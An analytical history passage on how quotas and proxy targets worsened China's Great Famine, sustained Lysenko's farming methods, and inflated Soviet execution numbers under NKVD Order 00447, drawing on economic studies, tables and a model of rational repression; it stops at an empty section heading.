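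Reported yields were a proxy target for the food that China needed to feed its people and pay for industry. As Goodhart's law predicts, they stopped being a reliable measure once they became a target. Unlike the clinic doctor's duplicate patient entries, which hide poor treatment without making it worse, the false harvest reports worsened the food shortage because the state used them to decide how much food to take from the peasants.

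### Record exports in 1959

China exported 4.16 million tons of grain in 1959, about twice as much as in 1957 and more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. The government used grain exports to pay for machinery and equipment. Meng and colleagues estimate that people needed an average of 1,871 calories a day for heavy labour and healthy child development. The exported grain could have supplied that much to about 22 million people for a year.

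In 1960, the worst year of the famine, China exported another 2.72 million tons of grain. State granaries held 16.5 million tons, so the state had food it could have released. It also had no obvious urgent need for foreign currency, since its reserves were stable and it had no serious trade deficit. Fan and colleagues take the exports as a sign that Beijing did not know how little grain the villages had.

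*The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* used county-level data to estimate how grain exports affected death rates. When China exports more of one crop, counties that specialise in that crop should lose more grain than others. The study compared counties on this basis and found that higher exports substantially raised death rates. Still, exports in the late 1950s were about 2 percent of production, so they can account for only a small part of the shortage. Cancelling them would have helped villages only if the government had sent the grain there instead of to the cities.

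### Did higher targets cause more deaths?

The government set yield targets by location, and places differ in soil, climate and much else, so simply comparing counties with high and low targets could mislead. Liu and Zhou instead compared counties near the lines where the target changed. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a line should have been similar in most respects other than their targets.

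They found that a target one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between counties, raised the death rate in 1960 by 18 per thousand. Higher targets led to excessive procurement, which led to famine. In He and Wu's county records, the average death rate rose from between 10 and 13 per thousand in ordinary years to 28 in 1960, an increase about as large as the effect of one standard deviation.

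This method works only if nothing else that affected deaths changed at the same lines, and the result may not apply to counties far from them. Still, the result is the most direct evidence that the targets themselves caused deaths, because bad weather and the general upheaval of 1958 would have affected both sides of a line.

### Why did productive regions suffer most?

Meng and colleagues found that provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine. In ordinary years, a province's death rate had little to do with how much grain it grew per person.

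They did not trust the official harvest figures, so they estimated production from temperature, rainfall, the quality and area of the land, and the rural population. They also checked 511 counties using the 1990 census. In a severe famine, more infants die and women have fewer babies, so fewer people born in those years appear in a later census. Counties with better natural conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors born during the famine.

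Their explanation is a procurement system that took more from productive places and could not adjust when a harvest failed. The government set quotas in advance from past harvests, and checking a harvest often took over a year, so the latest reliable figures could be two years old. In an imaginary country that Meng and colleagues use to show the effect, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food:

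| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Expected harvest, allowing for a 20% chance of a bad year | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed procurement | 106 | 29 | Receives 134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year, 20% smaller | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In this example's bad year, the country grows 336 tons and needs only 300, and nobody lies about the harvest, yet people in Region A go hungry. Region A is still the best farming region, but its harvest falls 50 tons below normal, while Region B's falls 34, and neither quota changes.

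To estimate how much inflexible procurement contributed to the famine in China, Meng and colleagues measured the gap between the harvest planners would have expected in each province and the harvest it probably had. They found higher death rates where the gap was larger, and conclude that inflexible procurement explains between 32 and 43 percent of famine deaths.

Meng and colleagues also argue that the countryside had enough food on average. After procurement from the 1959 harvest, rural people had an average of about 2,329 calories a day, almost three times the 804 they think necessary for survival and a quarter more than the 1,871 needed for heavy labour. If so, the famine required a very unequal distribution of food.

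In He and Wu's data, death rates rose by about 30 per thousand in Anhui and Sichuan but only modestly in Shanxi and Jiangxi. But the claim that food was plentiful on average is weaker than it looks. The 2,329 calories equal about 0.65 kilograms of grain a day, including grain that villages needed for seed and animals. In the Soviet famine of 1921–22, regions starved when they kept less than 0.63 kilograms. Soviet and Chinese peasants may have had different needs, but the margin was probably thin. The average in He and Wu's county records is even lower, under 0.45 kilograms in the famine years, partly because they divide the grain among everyone in the county and not just its rural people. Meng and colleagues' main sample also leaves out Sichuan, one of the provinces where the famine was worst.

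### Promotion and excessive procurement

Provincial leaders had personal reasons to collect too much grain. Full members of the party's Central Committee had much more power, status and privileges than alternate members, who ranked below them. An alternate member who impressed Mao might be promoted to full member. Full members had less to gain, because their next step was the Politburo, which very few people reached.

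*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) used this difference to study the effect of ambition. It found that excessive procurement was about 3 percent higher in provinces run by alternate members than in those run by full members, which corresponded to about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people. Political rank alone explained about 17 percent of the excess death rate.

Leaders of different rank might also have differed in experience, ideology or other ways. A follow-up study, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), therefore compared leaders just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The difference in procurement between these leaders was three times the average difference between all full and alternate members. This fits the career explanation well, since the alternate members closest to promotion had the most reason to impress Mao.

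### Where these explanations compete and combine

Researchers disagree mainly about why quotas did not fall with the harvest. Meng and colleagues blame a slow bureaucracy, but Fan and colleagues reply that the system had adjusted quotas before. After the floods of 1954, the state cut procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent the province 0.45 million tons from elsewhere. Between 1954 and 1962, provinces with falling harvests generally delivered less grain in every year except 1959 and 1960.

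The relief given after the 1954 flood is good evidence that procurement was not always rigid, although Meng and colleagues say it was not in proportion to the losses. But a flood is hard to hide, while Beijing could not see a poor harvest if the province reported a record one. The purge of 1957 had also removed many of the statisticians who could have checked. Probably the system had always been slow to adjust, and false reports took away most of its flexibility.

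Meng and colleagues accept that exaggerated reports would have worsened the effects of inflexible quotas by raising the harvest that planners expected. Honest officials could have prevented the famine if false reports were the whole problem, but many people would have died even with honest reports if the quotas were also too slow to change.

Exaggerated harvest reports do not by themselves explain which provinces suffered most. Guangdong and Yunnan reported about three times their true harvests, but neither is among the nine provinces that Fan and colleagues list as the worst affected. Guizhou exaggerated much less but was one of the three worst. Meng and colleagues found that their measures of political zeal explained far less of the difference between provinces than farm productivity did. But such comparisons miss the effect of Mao's pressure for record harvests, because that pressure affected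 every province.

Kung and Chen's findings fit more easily with the others. Unrealistic targets encouraged officials to promise too much, ambition and fear made them try to deliver it, and outdated or false information kept the quotas high as harvests fell. As with the Soviet studies, adding up the percentages would count some deaths twice because, for example, an ambitious leader who exaggerates the harvest also widens the gap between expected and actual production.

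### How many people died?

Fan and colleagues use official death rates to calculate about 17 million excess deaths: perhaps 1 million in 1958, then about 4.1 million in 1959, 10.1 million in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961. Meng and colleagues cite a similar total of 16.5 million from the demographer Ansley Coale, along with much higher estimates of 30 million from Judith Banister and 45 million from the historian Frank Dikötter. Even the lowest of these totals is nearly twice the highest common estimate for the Soviet famine of 1932–33.

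Estimates of the famine's death toll vary widely, partly because officials hid deaths at the time and the government later played down the total, so researchers correct the death registers by different amounts.

They also use different years to set the normal death rate. Fan and colleagues use the average for 1955–57, while Meng and colleagues use years both before and after the famine. In a population of about 650 million, lowering the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand people a year adds about 2 million excess deaths to a three-year estimate.

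Some totals also cover more than others. Rothschild (2025), in *State Repression and Selective Expression*, puts deaths during the whole Great Leap Forward of 1958–62 at up to 45 million and attributes them to forced labour as well as violent collectivisation. Later censuses can help correct the registers, but they cannot fully settle the number of infant deaths because they cannot distinguish a baby who died in 1960 from one who was never born. Infant deaths and missing births could both contribute to the gap reported by He and Wu, who found that the generation born during the famine was 26 percent smaller than the one before it.

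## Why did both states enforce farming methods that failed?

Both governments also told peasants how to farm, and some of the methods they ordered wasted labour or reduced harvests. The best-known promoter of such methods was Trofim Lysenko (1898–1976), a Soviet agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family. He started with a seed treatment that had a real effect, though a much smaller one than he claimed.

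### What Lysenko claimed

Winter wheat needs a long cold spell before it will form ears. Farmers sow it in autumn so that it gets the cold in the ground, but a very hard winter kills the young plants. Lysenko proposed wetting and chilling the seed and then sowing it in spring. He called this vernalisation. The treated plants can ripen the same summer. Researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied the effect before him, but none had found that it increased yields.

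Lysenko said chilling the seed would greatly increase yields. He later added that the treatment changed the plant's heredity, permanently turning winter wheat into spring wheat. Geneticists knew this was false, but a careless experiment can seem to confirm it. If a bag of winter wheat contains a few stray seeds of spring wheat, and someone sows it in spring without chilling it enough, only the strays produce grain. The next year's crop is then all spring wheat, although no plant has changed its heredity.

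*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that in November 1929 four specialists called vernalisation promising but advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. The government, which had just forced peasants into collectives, ignored the advice and ordered farms to start using the method in 1931. Food was short, and Lysenko promised faster results than anyone else. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed a new variety, and he offered to do it in two or three.

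Lysenko also had scientific support. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, praised his work at an international congress in 1932. Vavilov had collected crop plants from all over the world, and vernalisation let him control when they flowered so that he could cross them (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017, *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*). The historian Nils Roll-Hansen argues that Lysenko's early experiments fitted the plant physiology of the time, according to *Why dogma into science won't go* (2005), a Times Higher Education review of his book.

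In *Der Aufstieg des Lyssenkoismus*, Roll-Hansen also blames the "practice criterion", the idea that a theory should be judged by whether it works in practice. Many Soviet scientists accepted it, but it can't guard against bad science if the people promoting a method also decide how to measure its results.

### Questionnaires instead of trials

Lysenko claimed that vernalisation raised yields by 15 percent, but Memorial University's *Science & Politics in the Soviet Union* points out that he had no controlled experiments to support the figure. The usual account, repeated on the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2019), is that he relied on questionnaires that farms filled in.

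A questionnaire can show a gain of about that size even if the treatment does nothing. Suppose a farm manager sows treated seed on the best fields, which always yield 800 kilograms per hectare, and untreated seed on the rest, which yield 700. The manager can honestly report a 14 percent gain. A controlled trial would randomly assign parts of each field to treated or untreated seed, and repeat the comparison in many places. Lysenko rejected statistics altogether. Farm managers also had good reason not to tell the government that its method had failed.

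Borinskaya and colleagues write that by 1935 vernalisation had proved far too laborious and could do harm because fewer of the treated seeds sprouted. But the area sown with treated seed kept growing, from 2.1 million hectares in 1935 to 8.9 million in 1937 and 14 million in 1940, or about 13 percent of all cultivated land, according to the magazine Huxley. Some farms may have reported treated fields that did not exist. Officials could count hectares much more easily than measure extra grain, so the area became a proxy target for the harvest.

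Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies. This explanation suited Stalin, who called out "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko" during one of Lysenko's speeches in 1935, and it made criticism of the method look like disloyalty.

### Vavilov's death and the ban on genetics

Vavilov had collected seeds in about 50 countries and hoped to use them to end hunger. He lost the presidency of the Soviet agricultural academy in 1935. Over the next three years the police shot a successor and two of his deputies, and Lysenko became president in 1938. In June 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isaak Prezent, complained to the head of the government that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

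Some geneticists kept working and criticising Lysenko for another five years. After the war, Stalin faced another famine, which killed about two million people, and Lysenko offered another quick solution, "branching" wheat. He was growing it from 200 grams of seed Stalin had given him, and he promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. Ten years later, a commune in Henan announced almost the same yield as Lysenko had promised, in the first of China's "sputniks".

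The academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948, with about 700 people present. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's opening speech, which condemned genetics as reactionary. Only eight of the 56 other speakers defended genetics. At the end Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it", and three of the eight immediately recanted. Joseph Rapoport, another of the eight, never recanted, and the party expelled him.

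Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. Several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or senior positions. Officials removed genetics from teaching and destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments.

Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology* cautions that the outcome was less typical of Soviet science than people often think. Party officials planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum theory and relativity, for example, but dropped it because they needed physicists for nuclear research. The government wanted grain as badly as it wanted nuclear research, but Lysenko had persuaded its leaders that he could supply grain without genetics.

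After Stalin died in 1953, Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields. In 1955, more than 300 scientists, including the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko. He soon lost the presidency of the academy, but he stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser and kept government support until the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Genetics then returned to Soviet teaching. Even so, the man who had chaired the 1948 session led the academy from 1965 to 1978.

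### Did Lysenko reduce Soviet harvests?

Vernalisation can't have caused the famine of 1932–33, because even in 1935 farms used it on only a small part of their land. But the famine helped Lysenko. Afterwards, the agriculture minister told Vavilov to give Lysenko every assistance.

His effect on later harvests is harder to judge. Young (1978) reports in *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* that the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins examined wheat yields and found no clear sign that Lysenko's ideas had reduced them. They did find waste in one of Lysenko's methods, planting seeds in tight clusters, which cost an estimated one billion roubles.

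Some breeders also ignored Lysenko in practice. Pavel Luk'ianenko used genetic methods to develop a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, but at the 1948 session he credited Lysenko's doctrine for it. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov take his success as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less thorough than historians had believed.

Steady wheat yields are weak evidence that Lysenko did no harm, because varieties bred by scientists working freely might have yielded more. Young notes that no genetics textbook appeared in the Soviet Union between 1938 and the early 1960s. Most of the harm was probably in improvements that never happened, which would not have caused a sudden fall in the harvest.

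### Close planting and deep ploughing in China

China's new government took up Soviet biology in the early 1950s and persecuted geneticists who disagreed. Many Chinese agricultural scientists adopted it willingly, attracted by the promise that farmers could overcome natural limits. The government rehabilitated genetics in 1956, but some farming ideas based on Soviet biology persisted.

In 1958 Mao summed up his advice to farmers in eight words, which *Eight-Point Charter of Agriculture (1958)* translates as soil improvement, fertiliser, water conservancy, better seed, close planting, plant protection, field management and tool reform. Most of these are ordinary good farming practices, and the failures came from what officials did in their name.

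*Close planting* followed from Lysenko's denial that plants of the same species compete with one another. In fact they compete especially hard, because they need the same light, water and nutrients at the same time, and their roots reach the same depth. Crowded cereals grow thin stems that fall over, and the damp air between them encourages fungal disease. Denser planting does help a sparse field, up to a point, which may have made the advice sound reasonable.

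Sowing extra seed also uses up food that people could have eaten. Suppose a field yields 1,600 kilograms per hectare, roughly the Chinese average in 1958, from 150 kilograms of seed. If officials order the village to sow four times as much, the field has to produce 2,050 kilograms, or 28 percent more, just to leave the village with the same amount of food.

*Deep ploughing* can help where a hard layer of soil blocks the roots. But most of the nutrients and organic matter are near the surface, and very deep ploughing buries them under poorer soil. Digging one hectare one metre deep also means moving 10,000 cubic metres of earth, and Chinese farming had just lost a fifth of its workers.

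The Genetic Literacy Project's *How China engineered its agricultural revolution* (2026) attributes widespread crop failures to the two methods. It also describes farmers planting seeds a metre underground, but this probably confuses ploughing depth with planting depth, because a cereal seedling that deep would use up its stored food long before it reached the surface.

Tool reform also produced a failure, the two-wheeled plough with double blades. Mao called for six million of them in 1956. According to The Mao Era in Objects, the plough suited sandy or light clay soils but not China's terraces and small plots, and it was too complicated for many peasants to use. Many peasants resisted it, but officials promoted it again during the Great Leap Forward.

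The amount of grain lost to any of these methods is difficult to estimate because communes introduced them while also losing workers and land. Researchers have tried to measure the damage from another campaign, the one against sparrows.

### The campaign against sparrows

Farmers had told Mao that sparrows ate their grain, so in 1955 he put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Down To Earth's *World Sparrow Day 2025* (2025) reports one calculation that each sparrow ate 4.5 kilograms of grain a year. People destroyed nests, shot birds with slingshots and banged pots to keep them flying until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in 1958 and 1959, which by the official reasoning should have saved 9 million tons of grain a year.

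The calculation left out the insects that sparrows eat. Sparrows eat mostly grain in winter, but insects can make up 70 to 80 percent of what their young eat in spring and summer. The biologist Zhu Xi had warned Mao about this, and pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to wipe out sparrows in 1744, suffered an outbreak of pests and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead despite the warning, although the development economics site VoxDev attributes the disaster to a failure to anticipate indirect effects.

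Frank, Wang and colleagues estimated the damage in *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025). Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so they used modern sightings, climate, soil and altitude to score how well each county suited the birds. Counties with higher scores should have had more sparrows to lose. They then compared changes in harvests and human deaths across counties, using county histories published in the 1990s, when local officials no longer had targets to meet. The harvest data cover 610 rural counties.

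The average death rates show how the comparison works:

| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Counties less suited to sparrows | Counties more suited to sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–57 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| 1958–61 | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| Increase | 6.1 | 8.9 |

Death rates rose everywhere, but they rose by 2.8 per thousand more in the counties that suited sparrows. The campaign caused this difference if death rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In Frank and colleagues' full model, which gives more weight to more populous counties, the difference is 5.1 per thousand for the whole period and 13.1 for 1960 alone.

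They also found that a sparrow score one standard deviation higher reduced rice output by 5.3 percent and wheat output by 8.7 percent in 1958–61, and raised the 1960 death rate by 3.3 per thousand, or 9.6 percent of that year's average. Nationwide, they estimate that the campaign led to the loss of 27 million tons of rice and wheat and nearly two million lives in 1959–61. The lost grain equals the amount officials had reasoned the campaign would save over three years.

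The crop estimate is more secure than the death estimate. Before 1958, harvests had not been falling in the counties that suited sparrows, and the results for rice and wheat hold up when the researchers allow for how well each county suited those crops. The result for deaths over 1958–61 is clear when they split the counties into two groups, but not when they use the exact sparrow score. The national totals also assume that the damage rose linearly with the score. Nobody recorded insect numbers by county, so the study can't directly confirm that insects ate the missing grain.

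Scientists protested again as insects spread in 1959, and in November the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. In March 1960 he decided to replace sparrows with bedbugs on the list. By then China had almost no sparrows left, and it reportedly imported 250,000 from the Soviet Union.

### Bad farming or procurement?

Frank and colleagues estimate that killing the sparrows accounts for about 20 percent of the crop losses during the famine but only 6.5 percent of the deaths. The second figure is a share of all deaths in those years, including ordinary ones, so it isn't quite comparable to the first. The two million deaths attributed to killing the sparrows are about 4 to 13 percent of excess deaths, depending on which total for the famine is right. Even 13 percent is below 20 percent, so deaths were not simply proportional to the loss of grain.

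The timing suggests that procurement helped cause the extra deaths. In the counties that suited sparrows, rice damage was worst in 1960 and 1961, and wheat damage was worst in 1961. But most of the extra deaths came in 1960, when the state took an unusually large share of those counties' crops. In 1961 it took less, and the extra deaths largely disappeared although harvests were still poor. The government also began other relief around then, sending grain to the countryside and letting peasants grow sweet potatoes, which it did not collect, on private plots. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of the sparrows could have killed so many people without the procurement rules.

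Bad farming and procurement were partly connected, though. The government raised quotas in the counties where the campaign against sparrows did the most damage, probably because it expected killing sparrows to increase harvests. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still saying that the campaign had succeeded and that crop yields were growing steadily.

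## How did Soviet police come to have quotas for executions?

In the summer of 1937 the Soviet government gave each region a number of people to shoot and a number to send to camps, much as it set quotas for grain deliveries. Local officials had often objected that their grain quotas were too high, but many asked for higher execution quotas. By November 1938 the police had shot about five times as many people as the original plan allowed.

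The NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry, carried out the plan. It ran the secret police and the labour camps. Stalin had appointed Nikolai Yezhov to head it in September 1936.

### Where the first numbers came from

Collectivisation left a large group of people whom the government distrusted. Many exiled kulaks were finishing their sentences or running away, and some had found work in the towns. In 1936 a new constitution restored the vote to former kulaks, priests and others who had lost it. The country was due to elect a parliament on 12 December 1937, by secret ballot and with several candidates for each seat, and regional party leaders warned that enemies would take advantage of the election. According to *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (Jansen and Petrov, 2002), Stalin also expected a war and feared that such people would help an invader.

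On 2 July 1937 the Politburo told regional leaders to register the kulaks and criminals who had returned home, and to report within five days how many they proposed to shoot and how many to lock up. At this stage, some regions wanted to kill more people than the central leadership would allow. Nikita Khrushchev, then head of the party in Moscow, listed 41,305 people, 8,500 of them for execution. The NKVD chief in Western Siberia, S. N. Mironov, listed 10,924 for execution. Yezhov and his deputy, Mikhail Frinovsky, cut both execution figures to 5,000.

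Yezhov also called regional NKVD chiefs to a meeting in Moscow on 16 July. Mironov later said that Yezhov had threatened the slower ones, and that they went home depressed. Another chief, A. I. Uspensky, remembered them trying to outdo one another with enormous figures. Both men gave these accounts as prisoners in 1939, after Yezhov's fall from power, so they had good reason to blame him. Both accounts may still be true, since fear and ambition could each have led the chiefs to send Moscow high figures.

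### Order 00447

Yezhov signed Order 00447 on 30 July, and the Politburo approved it the next day. Orton (2023), in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)*, gives most of the text. The order lists nine categories of victim, which overlap a good deal:

- Three categories cover former kulaks who had come home after serving their sentences, who had escaped or gone into hiding, or who had belonged to rebel, "fascist" or bandit groups.
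- One covers members of banned parties, officials of the tsarist state and people who had fought against the Bolsheviks in the Civil War.
- One covers members of alleged underground and spy organisations that investigators had already "unmasked".
- One covers kulaks, clergy and other supposed enemies who were already in prisons, camps or labour settlements.
- Two cover criminals such as robbers and horse thieves, either at large or in camps.
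- The ninth adds no new group, but makes all these people liable to arrest wherever they lived or worked.

Most categories applied only to people still active against the government. But the order did not define such activity, and Paul Gregory's chapter *The Great Terror* points out that in practice people counted as enemies because of who they were. People who had already served their sentences could still be counted as enemies.

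Officials had to sort their victims into two categories. They were to shoot those in the first, the "most active", and send the rest to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. Each region had a "limit", the NKVD's term for its approved number of executions or camp sentences. The limits for 64 regions and the camp system add up to 75,950 executions and 193,000 camp terms. The total includes 10,000 executions of people who were already prisoners in the camps. In most of the country the operation was to start on 5 August and finish within four months, just before the election.

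Three-man tribunals called troikas passed the sentences. They usually consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the local party leader and a prosecutor. The accused did not attend, had no lawyer and could not appeal. Investigators could use a confession in place of other evidence, and they got confessions by torture, by promising to spare relatives or by offering prison instead of death.

Gregory calculates that the plan required 883 executions and 2,240 camp sentences every working day. No tribunal could examine cases properly at that speed. The Leningrad troika condemned 658 people to death on 9 October 1937. In a ten-hour day, that would have left less than a minute for each person.

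### Why did the limits keep rising?

Yezhov forbade regional chiefs to exceed their limits on their own authority, but told them to send him a request with reasons if they needed more. They could reduce the numbers without asking anyone.

These rules make sense if Moscow wanted to decide how many people died but also wanted local officials to keep looking for enemies. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) describes how limits had worked as a real ceiling in 1930, during the first campaign against the kulaks. Some regions asked for higher limits then too, but the party's Central Committee refused and demanded that they stick to its decision. In the first months of that campaign, the police sent about 65,000 people to camps or execution, against a limit of 60,000. In 1937 Moscow usually granted such requests. That October Yezhov told the new NKVD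 chief in Smolensk that he could have whatever limits he needed, and added, "better too far than not far enough".

Officials also had reason to fear asking for too little. The NKVD chief in Omsk, E. P. Salyn, reportedly objected to the quota system. He lost his post on 23 July, and the police arrested him in August. Omsk's first limit was 1,000 executions. On 10 December the man then in charge told Yezhov that the region had condemned 11,050 people to death, and asked him to approve the 50 death sentences that exceeded the latest limit.

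Interrogations also produced more names. Yezhov had ordered investigators to uncover each prisoner's "criminal ties", so they tortured prisoners into naming friends and colleagues. If every prisoner names five others, one arrest leads to 5 more, then 25, then 125. Gregory and colleagues describe a man in Novosibirsk who implicated five supposed conspirators and two witnesses. A local office that had such names on file but did not ask to arrest more people could come under suspicion itself.

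Execution limits were easier to meet than grain quotas, because the police could always make an innocent person confess to spying. The number of sentences was a proxy target for the removal of real enemies, and as Goodhart's law would predict, it soon became a poor measure of how many real enemies there had been. One officer in a remote Siberian town complained that he could process only three cases a day, but then submitted 260 cases for execution in less than two weeks.

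### The Gorky telegram and the final totals

On 4 February 1938, the operation was two months past its deadline. That day Yuly Kaganovich, the party leader in the Gorky region, sent Stalin a coded telegram, which appears in the Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region*. He reported that the troika had finished its work and sentenced 9,600 people, within the region's limit. But he said local authorities had discovered more hostile kulaks and former White soldiers, so he asked for another 3,000 executions and 2,000 camp sentences, and for an extension until 20 March.

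Gorky had already received permission for 1,000 extra executions in October. Four days before the telegram, the Politburo had approved another 57,200 sentences across the country, 48,000 of them executions. Between February and the end of August it approved almost 90,000 more.

Gregory and colleagues give the totals for the whole operation:

| | Executions | Camp or prison terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
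| First limits, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
| Increases that the Politburo approved | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases that the NKVD approved alone | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
| All approved sentences | 356,105 | 397,210 | 753,315 |
| Sentences that the troikas passed | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

The troikas passed 5.1 times as many death sentences as the first limits allowed, and twice as many camp or prison sentences. Death sentences made up 28 percent of the planned total and 50 percent of the actual total.

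### Were there 387,000 victims or 681,000?

Gregory's chapter states that the police shot 681,000 people under Order 00447. This is too high, and the paper he wrote with Schröder and Sonin gives almost 387,000. The larger number covers every kind of political case in 1937–38. A document from December 1938, when Yezhov handed the NKVD over to his successor, shows how the two figures fit together. It counts death sentences from October 1936 to the start of November 1938:

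| Type of case | Death sentences |
|---|---|
| Order 00447 | 386,798 |
| National operations | 236,751 |
| Military and other courts | 44,756 |
| Total | 668,305 |

A later official count recorded 681,692 death sentences for 1937 and 1938, though Jansen and Petrov think it is slightly incomplete. Order 00447 accounts for about 57 percent of that total.

Most of the others came from the "national operations", which the NKVD ran at the same time against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities whom Stalin suspected of helping foreign powers. Together with Order 00447, they made up the mass operations, the secret police campaigns of 1937–38 against whole categories of people. The national operations had no limits, and about 74 percent of the people sentenced in them received the death penalty. The police therefore did not need a numerical target to kill on this scale. These figures do not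 prove that limits restrained the killing, because Moscow may have considered the supposed foreign agents more dangerous.

### Did Moscow or the regions drive the growth?

*Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (Ellman, 2010) found that the regions influenced almost every part of the operation, including the choice of target groups, the first limits, the extensions and the final number of victims. Some of the terror happened without Moscow's authorisation. Ellman concluded that the regions played a "significant, but subordinate, role".

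The table of totals supports him. Regions requested the increases, but more than four-fifths of those the Politburo approved were for executions. If Stalin had only been giving way to eager subordinates, he could have granted them camp sentences instead. The troikas also passed about 30,700 more death sentences than anyone had approved, or 8 percent of the total. Gregory and colleagues suggest that the paperwork for some executions was still unfinished when Stalin halted the operation in November 1938.

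It is less clear who authorised the 300,615 sentences that the Politburo never formally approved. Jansen and Petrov think Stalin probably agreed to them orally or in notes on the requests. Gregory and colleagues are less sure, and point out that the missing approvals later made it easier for Stalin to blame Yezhov. An article for the Hoover Institution says the limits "were forgotten" as the terror spread. That is hard to reconcile with the request from Omsk, where an official who had overseen 11,000 death sentences still wanted permission for 50 more.

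### Could killing innocent people have been rational?

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin offer an explanation that does not depend on Stalin being mad. In their model, a ruler wants to stay in power and will lose it if enemies make up too large a share of the population. Enemies hide, so the police cannot identify them reliably. The ruler knows this and must decide how many suspects to kill or imprison.

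Suppose there are 10 enemies among 1,000 people, and the police have a test that is right 90 percent of the time. It flags 9 of the 10 enemies. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 990 innocent people, which is 99. Only 9 of the 108 suspects, or about 8 percent, are enemies. A ruler who kills all 108 knows that 99 of them are probably innocent, but has reduced the number of enemies from 10 to 1.

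The ruler may not need to go that far. In the model, the share of the population that he removes is

*m = (α − θ) / (q − θ)*

where α is the share of enemies in the population, θ is the largest share that he can safely tolerate, and q is the share of suspects who really are enemies. If he can tolerate 5 enemies per 1,000, the example gives (0.01 − 0.005) / (0.083 − 0.005), or about 6.4 percent of the population. The result depends heavily on how good the test is:

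| Accuracy of the test | Enemies flagged | Innocent people flagged | People removed | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 | 64 | 59 |
| 80% | 8 | 198 | 148 | 142 |

Worse information leads the ruler to kill more people, because each death is less likely to remove an enemy. This is the main conclusion of the paper's published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011).

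Gregory and colleagues give evidence that Soviet leaders did think this way. According to one historian they cite, Stalin said that killing suspects would achieve its goal even if only 5 percent were enemies. Yezhov told his officers that shooting an extra thousand people would not matter much. In 1930, by contrast, the Politburo complained when officials treated ordinary peasants as kulaks, and the police looked into some of the victims' appeals. About a third of the people arrested that year ended up in camps or dead, compared with 85 percent in 1937.

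However, Vyacheslav Molotov, who approved some of the quota increases with Stalin, claimed decades later that only one or two in ten of the victims had been innocent. Molotov had good reason to play down the crime. But if Stalin believed something similar at the time, he badly underestimated how many victims were innocent and did not knowingly accept the deaths of a large innocent majority.

The model also doesn't easily explain the national operations. Gregory and colleagues argue that these operations needed no limits because the police could easily identify enemies by nationality. Yet they mention in a footnote that only 390 of the 4,142 people the NKVD arrested in the Perm region's German operation were Germans. Jansen and Petrov report that Germans made up little more than a third of those convicted in the German operation nationwide.

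A more basic difficulty is that killing suspects reduces the share of enemies in the population only if the police identify enemies better than chance. If they choose victims at random, enemies make up the same share of the survivors as before, however many people die. The Soviet police relied on tortured prisoners naming their acquaintances, which may not have been much better than chance. The model also leaves out the new enemies a ruler makes by killing people's relatives. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the three Soviet campaigns they studied are consistent with the model but do not prove it.

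### Historians who doubt that the terror was rational

Some writers have blamed the terror on paranoia, or on the violent culture in which Stalin grew up. Others see it as the product of infighting that nobody fully controlled, or as several campaigns with separate causes. Against the last two views, Far Outliers' *Stalin's Great Terror and Its Mitigation* (2014) reproduces the argument that the various campaigns began and ended together and so probably belonged to one plan.

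The order's timing also suggests planning. Jansen and Petrov connect the four-month deadline with the election, and in 1939 Stalin credited the repression with making the vote a success. But the party abandoned contested elections in October 1937, and the killing continued for almost a year after the vote. Fear of war better explains the killing in that later period.

Paranoia and calculation can coexist, though. Gregory and colleagues take Stalin's beliefs about his enemies as given and ask what he would do to stay in power. They admit that most victims were no threat to him, even a future one. A ruler who wildly overestimates the number of his enemies can still remove them methodically, and most of the harm then comes from his mistaken belief.

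### What the army purge adds

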